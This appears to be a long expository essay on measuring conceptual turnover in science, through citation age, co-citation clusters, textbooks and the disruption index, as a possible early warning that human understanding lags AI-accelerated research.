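# Measuring conceptual turnover in science as an early signal that human understanding is falling behind

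## What is conceptual turnover, and why might it warn of a lag in understanding?

Conceptual turnover is the rate at which a scientific field replaces the concepts, theories and standard works it relies on. Researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, look for it in the papers that scientists cite, the words they use and the textbooks they teach from. As AI systems take over more research, a rise in turnover might also be an early sign that people's understanding is falling behind what their fields produce.

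Geologists changed frameworks in the 1960s and 1970s, and the change is well documented. Until then, most believed that continents stayed in place and that mountain ranges formed from geosynclines, regions of the crust that sank and later rose. They replaced this view with plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates and mountains rise where plates collide. Harry Hess's "History of Ocean Basins", one of the papers behind the change, came out in 1962, and citations to it peaked around 1968.

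Stewart, Hagstrom and Small (1981), in *The Breakup and Dispersion of a New Conceptual "Continent"*, followed the change using co-citation analysis, which counts how often later papers cite the same two articles together and treats articles often cited together as parts of one body of ideas. In the data for 1970, the plate tectonics articles formed a cluster. By 1973 and 1975 that cluster had dispersed because geologists were applying the theory to other areas, such as the geology of the continents, and new clusters had formed around newer interests such as volcanic "hot spots". The cluster broke up because the theory had succeeded, so it would be a mistake to read the break-up as a decline.

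The vocabulary of books changed a little later. In *Charting the Geosciences with Google Ngram Viewer*, Brandt (2018) plotted how often "geosyncline" and "plate tectonics" occur in a collection of more than five million scanned books. The new term displaced the old one in the mid-1970s. Brandt warns that the curves may lag behind the research because the collection contains no journal articles.

Textbooks show how the change reached students. Bourgeois (2018), in *Evolution of Evolution of the Earth, 1971*, compared successive editions of a historical geology textbook by Robert Dott and Roger Batten. The first edition, in 1971, left moving continents until Chapter 18, at the end of the book, and presented them as something the accumulated evidence led up to. The second edition, in 1976, presented plate tectonics as the theory that made sense of Earth history and covered it before the detailed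 accounts of particular regions. By the third edition, in 1981, plate tectonics was an established teaching concept, and the book included a colour supplement of plate reconstructions.

The 1976 edition came fourteen years after Hess's paper. That figure rests on one textbook, and the citation cluster may well have formed before 1970, which was only the first year that Stewart and colleagues examined. Still, the rough order (research papers, then books at large, then the structure of a course) matters for an early warning, because a measure built on textbooks would show a change years after one built on citations.

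### What counts as turnover

Turnover is different from growth. A field can double its yearly output of papers without replacing any of its ideas, if the new papers apply those ideas to more cases. A geologist in 1950 who described another mountain belt as a geosyncline added to the literature but left the framework unchanged. Turnover is also different from correcting single facts. Plate tectonics changed how geologists interpreted many of their existing observations, whereas a better date for a lava flow changes one entry in a table.

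A field's standard works can also be rearranged without the field dropping an idea. Biologists accepted evolution throughout, but Dott and Batten's textbook moved it back as far as Chapter 10 when plate tectonics moved forward, then returned it to Chapter 3 in the fifth edition of 1994. Bourgeois recounts that the changes were made for teaching reasons and because of the public dispute with creationists.

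The best-known account of how scientific frameworks change comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve problems within a shared framework, from revolutions, in which they replace it. He called the framework a paradigm, meaning a set of achievements that for a time gives a community its model problems and solutions. As *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) summarizes the process, observations that the paradigm cannot explain lead to a crisis, which lasts until a new paradigm redirects research. If this account is right, turnover should stay low for long periods and then jump.

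Kuhn's revolutions are hard to count for two reasons. First, Kuhn never clearly defined "paradigm". *An Indicator of Research Front Activity* (2009) notes that Margaret Masterman made this point in 1970, and the term remained open to many meanings. Second, scientific frameworks sometimes change gradually. *In Search of Outstanding Research Advances* (2020) reports a citation study by Werner Marx and Lutz Bornmann, which found that cosmologists came to accept the Big Bang slowly and piece by piece, not in a single revolution. It therefore seems safer to treat turnover as a rate that can rise or fall than as a count of revolutions.

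The "half-life of knowledge", an older idea, comes close to a rate of conceptual turnover. It is the time after which newer work has superseded or refuted half of what a field knows, and is usually credited to the economist Fritz Machlup in 1962. By one estimate, an engineering degree had a half-life of 35 years in 1930 and about 10 in 1960. Greg Neimeyer and two colleagues polled psychologists, whose estimates for their discipline averaged a little over seven years, ranging from 3.3 to 19 depending on the specialty.

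Measuring the half-life of a field's knowledge would require a complete list of that knowledge at the start, but nobody can write one or say where knowledge ends and opinion or theory begins. The comparison with radioactive decay is also loose, because a field may not shed its beliefs at a constant proportional rate. Polling practitioners avoids the need for a list, but it records their impression of how fast things change.

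Measures of conceptual turnover count traces of knowledge, such as cited works, technical terms and textbook chapters, rather than knowledge itself. These traces do not correspond exactly to concepts. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) calls the structure of citation networks an indirect proxy for a field's conceptual structure, which works only if the way scholars communicate mirrors how they organise what they know.

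### Comprehension lag

Comprehension lag is the time between when a field establishes a result and when a community of people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. Some lag is ordinary, but it has come into discussion in 2026 because AI shortens the time it takes to reach a result without obviously shortening the time it then takes to understand it.

Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up so that others can follow it. Other mathematicians then digest the result, accept it and start to use it in their own work. Finally, the field absorbs it into textbooks and reference works, restated in its natural generality and with a better proof than the original. Tao calls this last stage canonicalization,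 and considers it the slowest, the most valuable and the one that AI tools can do least to speed up.

AI has already accelerated the first two stages in many cases, partly through proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof mechanically. If the later stages don't speed up too, work piles up in front of each of them. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Some of it can be seen in the Erdős problems database, a public collection of open questions, which by August 2026 held dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for them, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to do so.

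Tao's essay asks what would follow if AI became good at a reasonable share of research mathematics. Less than a month later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, treated this as having already happened. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, states that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. It calls problem-solving a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding, and warns that mass-producing "true/false" statements ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes a similar point about science in general, and suggests that each field track the gap between the findings it has verified and those its members can also explain, defend and contest.

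Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes that such a gap is new or a loss in his reply to the medallists, one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He sees expertise as selective and a machine-checked proof as one more tool. His argument shows that some lag is no cause for alarm, but it is a weaker answer to Tao, who worries about results arriving faster than the whole community, not just one member, can work through them. Tao also grants that the strain is older than AI, since the literature was already growing, proofs were getting longer and more specialised, and referees were overstretched.

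### From turnover to a warning

Comprehension lag is hard to observe directly because that would require testing what a community of people can explain. Conceptual turnover, however, leaves traces that a computer can count. The argument for using turnover as a signal of comprehension lag has three steps.

AI speeds up research, and the evidence for this is now strong in calculation and proof. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a benchmark that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under three dollars per correct answer. Another physicist reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced in ten hours the core of a doctoral thesis that once took a year and 500 pages of hand calculation.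 The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed say many of their colleagues now work much faster, and they describe an explosion of new papers.

Kuhn's account offers a reason to expect that faster research makes frameworks change faster, since researchers who get through normal science more quickly should also run into its anomalies sooner. But this is an inference, and there are grounds for doubt. In *The emergence of plate tectonics and the Kuhnian model of paradigm shift*, Marx and Bornmann (2013) studied the shift from a fixed to a mobile Earth and argued that a new paradigm succeeds only when several prerequisites are all met, including confirmation by independent data and methods. If so, greatly speeding up one of them may do little, because the paradigm can't succeed until the slowest is met. Kagan-Kans points out that physics, for example, still has to wait for experiments.

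The last step in the argument is that people cannot relearn at the new pace. Suppose a field changes its framework every T years, and its members need L years to absorb a new one and work it into their textbooks. While T is much longer than L, most researchers spend most of their careers working with ideas they have mastered. As T approaches L, they are always partway through relearning, and once T is shorter than L, the next framework arrives before the last one has reached the classroom. In geology, L was about fourteen years for plate tectonics. If a successor had appeared in 1972, it would have arrived while a textbook still left plate tectonics to its final chapter.

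This last step depends entirely on the speed of turnover. A change of framework does not in itself reduce understanding, and geologists could explain mountains better after theirs than before. The inference also assumes that L is fixed. Tao's view that canonicalization is slow, human and hard to optimise supports that assumption for mathematics, but AI tools that explained new ideas well might shorten L along with T.

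A rival prediction also begins with AI producing results in great numbers, but the concepts that people reason with might stay the same. Turnover would then remain flat, or even fall, as comprehension lag grew, so it would fail to warn of the lag.

*Quo Vadis?* (August 2026) concluded that AI systems had contributed to science but had not yet made discoveries that fundamentally change scientific views, and it described a gap between such discoveries and solving well-defined problems. A problem can be solved without producing a new concept. Tao thinks mathematicians could soon face an important theorem whose proof has passed every check, even though nobody can explain it. Such a proof would settle a question but barely change the textbooks.

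*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends this idea to the empirical sciences through an analogy with chess. The best chess programs play better than any human, but their calculations do not map onto the concepts people use to understand the game. Scientific models could likewise make highly accurate predictions in ways humans cannot understand. The German magazine Spektrum describes a small example in *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more"). An AI model found a better design for a gravitational-wave detector, and according to the magazine, nobody understands why it works.

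*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) imagines an extreme case in which AI systems develop new kinds of mathematics and pass them to one another but cannot explain them to people. The paper asks whether such an advance would count as a paradigm shift, and how anyone would recognise that it had happened. The second question matters more for a measure based on human citations, vocabulary and textbooks, because a framework that people never adopt leaves no trace of the kind that Stewart and colleagues, Brandt or Bourgeois found for plate tectonics.

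The indicator could also err in the opposite direction, giving a false warning while understanding improves. Some of what Kagan-Kans heard suggests that AI could let physicists calculate less, at least for a while, and return to older, more conceptual ways of working. Turnover might then rise because physicists were thinking harder about foundations.

Which of these outcomes is under way is an empirical question, and the evidence is scattered. The use of conceptual turnover to warn of a lag in understanding is a proposal that combines literatures that developed separately. Researchers who study citations, scientific vocabulary and textbooks have each measured some form of turnover, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. Writers who now worry about human understanding have mostly argued from cases and from principle. No study appears to have tested whether fields with faster turnover later show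 a longer lag.

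## What does the age of cited work reveal about how fast ideas are replaced?

Almost every scientific paper ends with a list of the works it cites, with their dates. If a field replaces its ideas quickly, those lists should be full of recent papers, because researchers have little use for work built on ideas their field has dropped. *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals* (Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz, 2022) traces the study of obsolescence, the decline in a work's use as it ages, back to 1927. Librarians took an early interest because they wanted to know which old volumes they could stop keeping.

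Reference age, the number of years between a paper and a work it cites, is easy to compute, and citation indexes reach back more than a century. The main weakness of reference age is that it also falls when a field starts to publish faster, even if nobody in the field has changed their mind.

### Reference age and half-life

A reference's age is the number of years between the publication of the cited work and the publication of the paper citing it. Researchers usually report the median or mean age of the references in all the papers a field published in a year. The mean is higher because a few very old works pull it up. For 2019 papers in ten leading general chemistry journals, Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz found a median of 5 years and a mean of about 9. In ten history journals, the median was 13 and the mean almost 22.

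Some researchers instead report the share of references above or below a certain age. The Price Index is the share that are at most five years old, and other studies report the share that are at least ten years old. When a field turns to newer work, its Price Index should rise and its share of old references should fall.

A journal's cited half-life is the median age of its articles cited in a given year. It reflects how long scientists keep using what the journal published, not the age of the work its own authors cite. A journal founded five years ago can't have a cited half-life above five years.

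Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The “half-life” of some scientific and technical literatures*, compared the ageing of literature with radioactive decay, hoping to help libraries plan their collections. A literature's "half-life" has come to mean the time during which half of the currently active literature was published, as *The ‘Half-Life’ of Periodical Literature* explains. Later writers usually credit Burton and Kebler with the idea, but *Unfounded attribution of the “half-life” index-number of literature obsolescence* (Száva-Kováts, 2002) showed that others had used the term earlier and that Burton and Kebler granted the comparison only "some validity". In 1961 Burton proposed "median age" instead, which describes the number better. Unlike a radioactive half-life, this number falls when new papers are added to the literature.

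In 1965, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, tried to separate the ageing of cited work from the growth of the literature. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, describes how Price plotted all the citations in an index for 1961 by the year of the cited work. Among older works, the number of citations halved for every 13.5 years further back, or about 5% a year. Price thought this decline matched the growth of the literature, so that works from 1913 received twice as many citations as works from 1900 because there were twice as many of them. Recent works received far more citations than this pattern would give. Price called the excess "immediacy" and attributed it to scientists' need for new material.

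Griffith added data for 1974, 1975 and 1986. Roughly half of all citations went to work from the previous five years. Over the 45 years before that, citations dropped by about 10% for each year further back. About half of this apparent ageing came from growth in the literature, which meant there were fewer older papers to cite.

### Looking back and following forward

Researchers can work backward, by taking one year's papers and checking how old their references are, or forward, by taking one year's papers and counting the citations they receive in each later year. In *Does Physics Literature Obsolesce?*, Line (1974) considered the forward method much more reliable, because a backward study misleads unless it corrects for changes in the size of the literature over time, which is hard to do precisely.

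Following papers forward avoids most of the growth problem. Each year brings more papers that might cite a given work, but also more works they could cite instead, and these effects cancel out if reference lists stay the same length. In practice the lists get longer. *The Memory of Science* (2016) puts the growth at 1.8% a year in references per paper and 4% a year in the number of papers. Longer lists give every old work more chances to be cited, so if a work's appeal fades by 5% a year, its annual citations would fall by only about 3% a year.

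Griffith reports a forward study of physics journals in the 1920s. Papers from 1905 and 1910 showed no ageing during the decade, while papers from the 1920s lost citations faster and faster. Physicists were building quantum mechanics at the time, so rapid ageing seems to have accompanied a change of framework in this case. But in any decade, papers lose citations fastest when they are young, so a fair test would compare the 1920s with a quieter period.

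The forward method can't measure how fast the papers of 2026 age until the 2030s. The backward method uses the references in those papers, which are available as soon as the papers come out. An early warning would therefore have to rely on the backward method and find some way to account for growth in the literature.

### Why growth makes references younger

Suppose a field's yearly output grows at a steady rate g. For every paper published this year, there were then e^(−ga) papers published a years ago. Suppose also that authors lose interest in a paper at rate d as it ages, so that a paper a years old has e^(−da) times a new paper's chance of a citation. Multiplying the number of papers by their chances, the number of references of age a is proportional to e^(−(g+d)a). The median reference age m is the age at which half of the references are younger:

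1 − e^(−(g+d)m) = 1/2, so m = ln 2 / (g + d).

If the literature grows by 5% a year (g) and a paper's chance of being cited falls by 5% with each year of age (d), both close to Griffith's estimates, the median age of cited work is 0.693/0.10, or 6.9 years. If growth doubles to 10% and authors treat old papers as before, the median falls to 4.6 years, even though ideas are not aging any faster.

| Growth in output (g) | Ageing of papers (d) | Median reference age | References up to 5 years old | References at least 10 years old |
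|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.9 years | 39% | 37% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.6 years | 53% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.6 years | 53% | 22% |
| 10% | 0% | 6.9 years | 39% | 37% |
| 0% | 5% | 13.9 years | 22% | 61% |

The ages of cited papers depend only on the sum of the field's growth rate, g, and the rate at which interest in a paper fades, d. A field that grows at 10% a year and in which interest never fades has the same spread of reference ages as one that grows at 5% a year and in which interest fades at 5% a year. Reporting the Price Index or the share of old references doesn't separate the two rates, since both measures depend on the same sum.

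In *A Model for Reference List Length of Scholarly Articles*, Ghaffari and Wilson (2023) explored the extreme case in which papers never age (d is zero) and authors are equally likely to cite any earlier paper. Reference lists in this model still look recent because most papers are recent, so a recent-looking list is weak evidence of ageing. The model correctly predicted that lists in chemistry, mathematics, economics and oncology would lengthen in step with the total number of papers from 2006 to 2016. This doesn't establish that papers never age, because they tested the length of the lists and not the ages of the works in them.

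They also point out a mistake in probability in much of the literature on obsolescence. A study of obsolescence needs the probability that an old paper is cited, but reference lists give the probability that a cited paper is old. In a field with 1,000 papers, 200 of them more than ten years old, authors might cite 100 papers this year, including 20 of the old ones. Only 20% of the cited papers are old, but this doesn't show neglect, because old and new papers had the same one in ten chance of being cited.

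The obvious correction is to divide the citations to each year's papers by the number of papers published that year. *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence* recommends this and finds that, without it, half-life fails a simple test of suitability. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* reports that citations in those journals fall almost exponentially with age, but that rescaling by the number of publications gives a power law, which has a much longer tail of old work. *The Time Dimension of Science* (2017) also concludes that rapid growth can hide the true pattern of ageing.

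The formula also assumes that a field has grown at the same rate for a long time, which is not true of a young field. With g + d at 10%, a field that began 20 years ago would have a median reference age of 5.7 years, because it has no papers older than 20 years to cite. After 40 years, the median would be about 6.75 years. *Science of science* (2022) notes that this kind of exponential growth is enough to explain a rising reference age and a falling Price Index.

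When growth speeds up, the median reference age falls slowly, because the old papers are still there to cite. If growth in the example jumped from 5% to 10%, the median would fall from 6.9 years to only 6.7 after three years and to 5.4 after ten. Even if output doubled in a single year, the median would be about 6.0. If authors' preferences changed instead and d doubled, the median would drop to 4.6 at once. A sharp fall in reference age within a year or two is therefore more likely to come from a change in what authors choose to cite, or in how soon new papers reach them, than from faster growth.

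### A century of references

*Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007), the first long-run study, examined references from 1900 to 2004 and found that cited work had been getting older since the mid-1960s. This contradicts the popular belief that scientific literature becomes obsolete ever faster. In the natural sciences and engineering, the median age rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, while in medicine it rose from about 4.5 to 5.5. Much of the change in the natural sciences came from papers between 21 and 50 years old, whose share of references had more than doubled since the early 1970s.

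Both world wars made references older too. Scientists published less, so those who did had fewer recent papers to cite and relied more on pre-war work. Larivière and colleagues think references have been getting older since the 1960s for a similar but milder reason, which is that output grew more slowly after the post-war boom. They compared the average age of cited papers with the average age of all existing papers, and the two moved together, almost as if authors had drawn their references at random.

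If that is right, the rise in reference age is weak evidence about how fast ideas are replaced. Larivière and colleagues still suggest that science has entered a period of what Kuhn called normal science, with no major revolutions since about 1975. But if reference age mechanically follows the growth of the literature, as they themselves argue, it would have risen after the boom whether or not there were revolutions. Some of the slowdown may also be an artifact of the index they used, which covered 3,590 journals in 1979 and only 3,718 in 2004.

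In astronomy, by contrast, the age of references had been rising since about 1970 but began to fall in 1991, the year physicists founded the preprint server arXiv. In nuclear and particle physics, which also relies on preprints, reference age began to fall in the mid-1990s. Larivière and colleagues attribute both declines to faster access to new research. When astronomers can read a paper months before a journal prints it, they cite it sooner, so reference age falls even if they accept and discard ideas at the same pace as before.

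### The dispute over online access

Evans (2008) argued in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* that online access had led scientists across fields to cite newer work. Evans combined a database of 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of when journals went online between 1998 and 2005. As more journal issues came online, authors cited fewer articles, and the articles they cited were more recent. Evans explained that readers who search and follow links quickly find the prevailing opinion, while readers who leaf through printed volumes also come across older and less popular work.

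If this is right, some conceptual turnover could come from fields dropping ideas before anyone has properly assessed them. In a University of Chicago press release, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), Evans compared new ideas to films: "If movies don't get watched the first weekend, they're dropped silently."

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, replied that in science as a whole references had been getting older and authors were spreading their citations over more papers. They called Evans's effect either marginal or an artefact, and suspected that he had not allowed for the delay between an article becoming available and being cited in print. But they acknowledge that their data did not record which journals were online. References could have aged for other reasons even if online access slowed that ageing, so the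 reply limits how large Evans's effect can have been but does not rule it out.

*On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014), a Google study with later data, found that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories, and it rose twice as much from 2002 to 2013 as from 1990 to 2001. Journals put most of their archives online in the later period, and search engines began to rank articles by relevance instead of listing the newest first. Verstak and colleagues conclude that easy access to old work affected citations more than the large number of new papers did. They also cite a study of usage logs in which readers who arrived from a search service were far more likely to open old articles than readers who were browsing.

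Google runs one of these search services, so it has an interest in this explanation, which rests mainly on timing. Still, growth can't easily account for the trend. In the simple model, a rise from 28% to 36% implies that g + d fell from about 13% a year to about 10%. The number of articles published each year almost tripled between 1990 and 2013, growing by nearly 5% a year. Unless growth was much faster before 1990, authors must have been losing interest in old work more slowly. The change in ranking might also reconcile the two findings, because Evans's data stop in 2005, when many readers may still have been using tools that put the newest articles first.

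*Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) reports a similar result from journals. Across 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013, the mean cited half-life was 6.5 years and grew by 0.13 years annually, or about two years over the whole period. The growth rate was the same in the 4,937 journals with unbroken records, which suggests that new journals did not distort it. In that group, half-lives rose in 209 of 229 subject categories. They rose especially fast in developmental biology, by 0.25 years annually.

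Most of the exceptions were in chemistry and engineering. Half-lives fell by 0.11 years a year in energy and fuels and by 0.07 in general chemistry journals, though they rose in organic chemistry. Verstak and colleagues found almost no change in the share of old citations in engineering and in chemistry and materials science. Nobody has explained these exceptions well. Davis and Cochran note that online tools can't explain a general rise that began in the 1960s, and suggest that photocopiers, fax machines and email may have contributed. They also speculate that funders have moved from fundamental to incremental and applied research, which would leave researchers citing an ageing set of founding papers. If so, older references would be a sign of slower turnover, but they did not test this.

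### Since 2019

Verstak's and Davis and Cochran's data both end in 2013, and the trend they found toward citing older work has since reversed. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled papers from 20 fields between 1980 and 2023. The average share of citations to work more than ten years old kept rising until 2019 and then fell, to 2.2% below its peak. The share fell most in two branches of computer science, by 12.8% in natural language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, both since about 2015. It also began falling in linguistics and mathematics before 2020, and in psychology and sociology in 2020.

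These declines began before many researchers used language models to write papers, so AI-assisted papers can't have started them. A study of AI's effect on references has to compare its figures with a trend that was already falling.

It is less clear whether the shift towards citing recent work reflects anything more than growth in the number of papers. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) studied papers posted on arXiv from 2013 to 2022. According to Wahle and colleagues, it found no such shift in traditional fields such as mathematics and physics, and suggested that fast-growing fields cite newer papers because there are more of them. Wahle and colleagues disagree, because the shift remains when they adjust for the volume of papers.

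Their adjustment doesn't settle the question. They divide a field's mean reference age by the logarithm of its yearly number of papers. If a field grew from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000 while its reference age stayed the same, the adjusted age would fall by a fifth. So the adjustment can produce a decline where there is none. It also uses the number of papers, although references get younger because of the rate of growth. Growth could also be enough to explain the largest fall, which was in natural language processing. In the simple model, if a field's growth had doubled from 5% to 10% in 2015 and its researchers had kept the same citing habits, the share of references at least ten years old would have dropped by about 13% by 2023. That is close to the observed fall, but it doesn't show that growth was the cause.

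Comparing fields is even less informative about turnover. Wahle and colleagues found a mean reference age of 9.5 years in medicine, 11.5 in mathematics and 11.8 in geology. They suggest that medicine's figure may be low partly because many medical journals limit the number of references, which could push authors towards recent studies. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz found large differences even between journals in the same subfield. It makes more sense to compare a field with its own past, taking its rate of growth into account.

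### Why authors stop citing a work

Even a perfect correction for growth would leave a problem, because authors stop citing works for very different reasons. Sometimes the work was wrong. In the early 1900s physicists published some 200 papers on N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that turned out to be a product of poor laboratory controls. Griffith reports that when Price mapped the references among these papers, most of them, apart from the reviews, cited only the 50 or so papers that came just before them. Price took this as a typical research front, the band of recent work on which scientists build. Judged by its references alone, N-ray research was an active young field, even though N-rays did not exist.

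At other times authors stop citing a work because everyone has accepted it. The sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1949, and Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, later popularised it as "obliteration by incorporation". Once an idea is common knowledge in a field, authors use it without naming a source. Cosmologists, for example, rely on relativity but rarely cite Einstein's papers. Ghaffari and Wilson give Newton's work as another example. *Top 100 Most-Cited Papers in Neuropathic Pain From 2000 to 2020* warns that even classic medical papers are cited less as their content becomes general medical knowledge, so a ranking by citations understates their influence.

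Plate tectonics probably went through this as well. Citations to Hess's paper had already peaked when the theory reshaped textbooks. That decline would count as obsolescence in any of the studies above, but geologists still used the idea and were just citing the paper less.

Younger reference lists are an ambiguous sign that understanding is falling behind. When a community absorbs a result into its textbooks, the stage Tao calls canonicalization, authors no longer need to cite the original, and their reference lists get younger because understanding has caught up. Lists also get younger when authors abandon old work without having understood it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know what later papers cite in place of the old work and whether they still use its ideas.

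## Can citation networks show one idea displacing another?

Younger reference lists show that authors have moved away from older work, but not what they cite in its place. The disruption index, also called the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"), is meant to show whether a particular paper has replaced the work it built on. To compute it, researchers check whether later authors who cite the paper also cite those earlier works. The paper may have replaced them if most of these authors don't cite them, and has probably added to them if most do.

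Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith developed the index for patents, and Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans soon applied it to scientific papers, according to *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026). It is now the best-known measure of whether new work displaces old work, and it has long been disputed.

### How the index works

Researchers call the paper they are scoring the focal paper. They collect every later paper that cites it, or any of its references, within a set period, often five years. They then count three groups:

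- F, the papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references
- B, the papers that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references
- R, the papers that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper

The disruption index is then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

If 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it together with some of its references, and 20 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. Pasin and Sixt (2023), in *Dimensions*, describe the same calculation as an average in which each later paper counts as 1 if it cites only the focal paper, −1 if it cites both the focal paper and some of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references.

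Scores run from −1, when every later paper cites the focal paper along with its references, to 1, when every later paper cites it but none of its references. A large R pulls the score towards zero. If 320 papers in the example, instead of 20, had cited only the references, the index would have been 40/400, or 0.1. Citations of the focal paper would have been the same, but most of the field would still have been using the older works without it.

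Two genetics papers show the contrast. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) give a score of 0.96 to James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. Later authors cited it without citing earlier work, such as the triple helix that Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed the same year. The 2001 paper on the draft human genome has a similar number of citations but scores −0.017. It built on what geneticists already knew about DNA, and most later papers that cited it also cited at least one of its references.

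An important paper can have a low score. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle and colleagues produced a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein had predicted decades earlier. The work won a Nobel Prize, but the paper scores −0.58 because it confirmed an existing theory and later authors kept citing the earlier work. The average for 877 Nobel-winning papers is only 0.1.

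Scores also depend on the database and on how long after publication researchers count citations. Pasin and Sixt, using another database and a five-year window, put the DNA paper at about 0.6. One of their samples excludes it because its reference list was too short. Lin and colleagues note that a score can take ten years or more to settle, especially for disruptive papers, which tend to gain recognition slowly. A paper from 2026 won't have a five-year score until 2031, so any scores for recent AI-assisted papers have to use shorter windows.

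### The reported decline

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that science and technology had become much less disruptive. According to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), the study's average disruption scores fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to values close to zero, across various disciplines. They fell from 0.36 to about 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. If the average score tracks turnover, then turnover slowed sharply over this period.

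*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces most of this decline to papers that the databases recorded as having no references. When a paper has no recorded references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper a score of F/F = 1, the highest possible.

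The 2023 data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Papers with a score of 1 made up only 4.3% of the sample, but they can drive the trend because nearly all other papers score close to zero. They alone add 0.043 to the average. The average would reach 0.36, the figure for the physical sciences in 1945, if 36% of the records scored 1 because they had no references and the rest scored zero.

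Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. They concluded that the falling curves reflected improvements in record-keeping.

The 2023 study included a test that might have caught this problem. Park and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same, and found that real papers scored lower than shuffled ones by a widening margin. But Holst and colleagues found that the average score in the shuffled networks fell almost exactly as it did in the real ones. A paper with no recorded references still has none after shuffling, so it keeps its score of 1.

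### The reply and what survives it

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that they had deliberately included papers without references because some founding works cite nothing. Their examples include Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography and Leo Kanner's 1943 description of autism.

They also challenged their critics' data. The 2023 study had relied mainly on Web of Science, a commercial database, whereas Holst and colleagues had drawn much of their evidence from SciSciNet, an open database where the proportion of works without references is about three times as high. SciSciNet includes at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which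 had recorded the references properly for 45 of them. The hand check is therefore good evidence of errors in SciSciNet but weak evidence of how many of the 972,161 papers in the original data were recorded incorrectly.

Scores still fell when Park and colleagues reran a regression that Holst and colleagues had designed to account for papers without references, and which also controls for the number of references. The predicted score fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. The fall for papers is also only about a fifth of those first reported for the physical and social sciences, though the comparison is rough because the regression adjusts for other factors as well.

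Park and colleagues also removed all papers without references from SciSciNet and ranked the rest by score. The average paper's rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the shift towards citing older work when measured in the same way. Ranks can fall this far while the raw average barely moves because scores are tightly packed around zero. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, gave the human genome paper a score of −0.005 instead of −0.017, and even −0.005 was low enough to put it in the bottom 13%. A fall of 15 percentile points might therefore amount to a few thousandths on the index.

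Their new test with shuffled networks is less convincing. They argue that shuffling effectively preserves R, so the standard index should follow similar paths in real and shuffled networks. They therefore dropped R from the formula and found that the score fell in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one. As they note, it stayed flat because almost no paper in a shuffled network cites both another paper and one of that paper's references, which keeps the average close to 1 in every year. Papers without references also score 1, so a change in their number would leave the shuffled line flat but still lower the real one. The test therefore can't rule out that such a change caused the decline, and the regression is better evidence.

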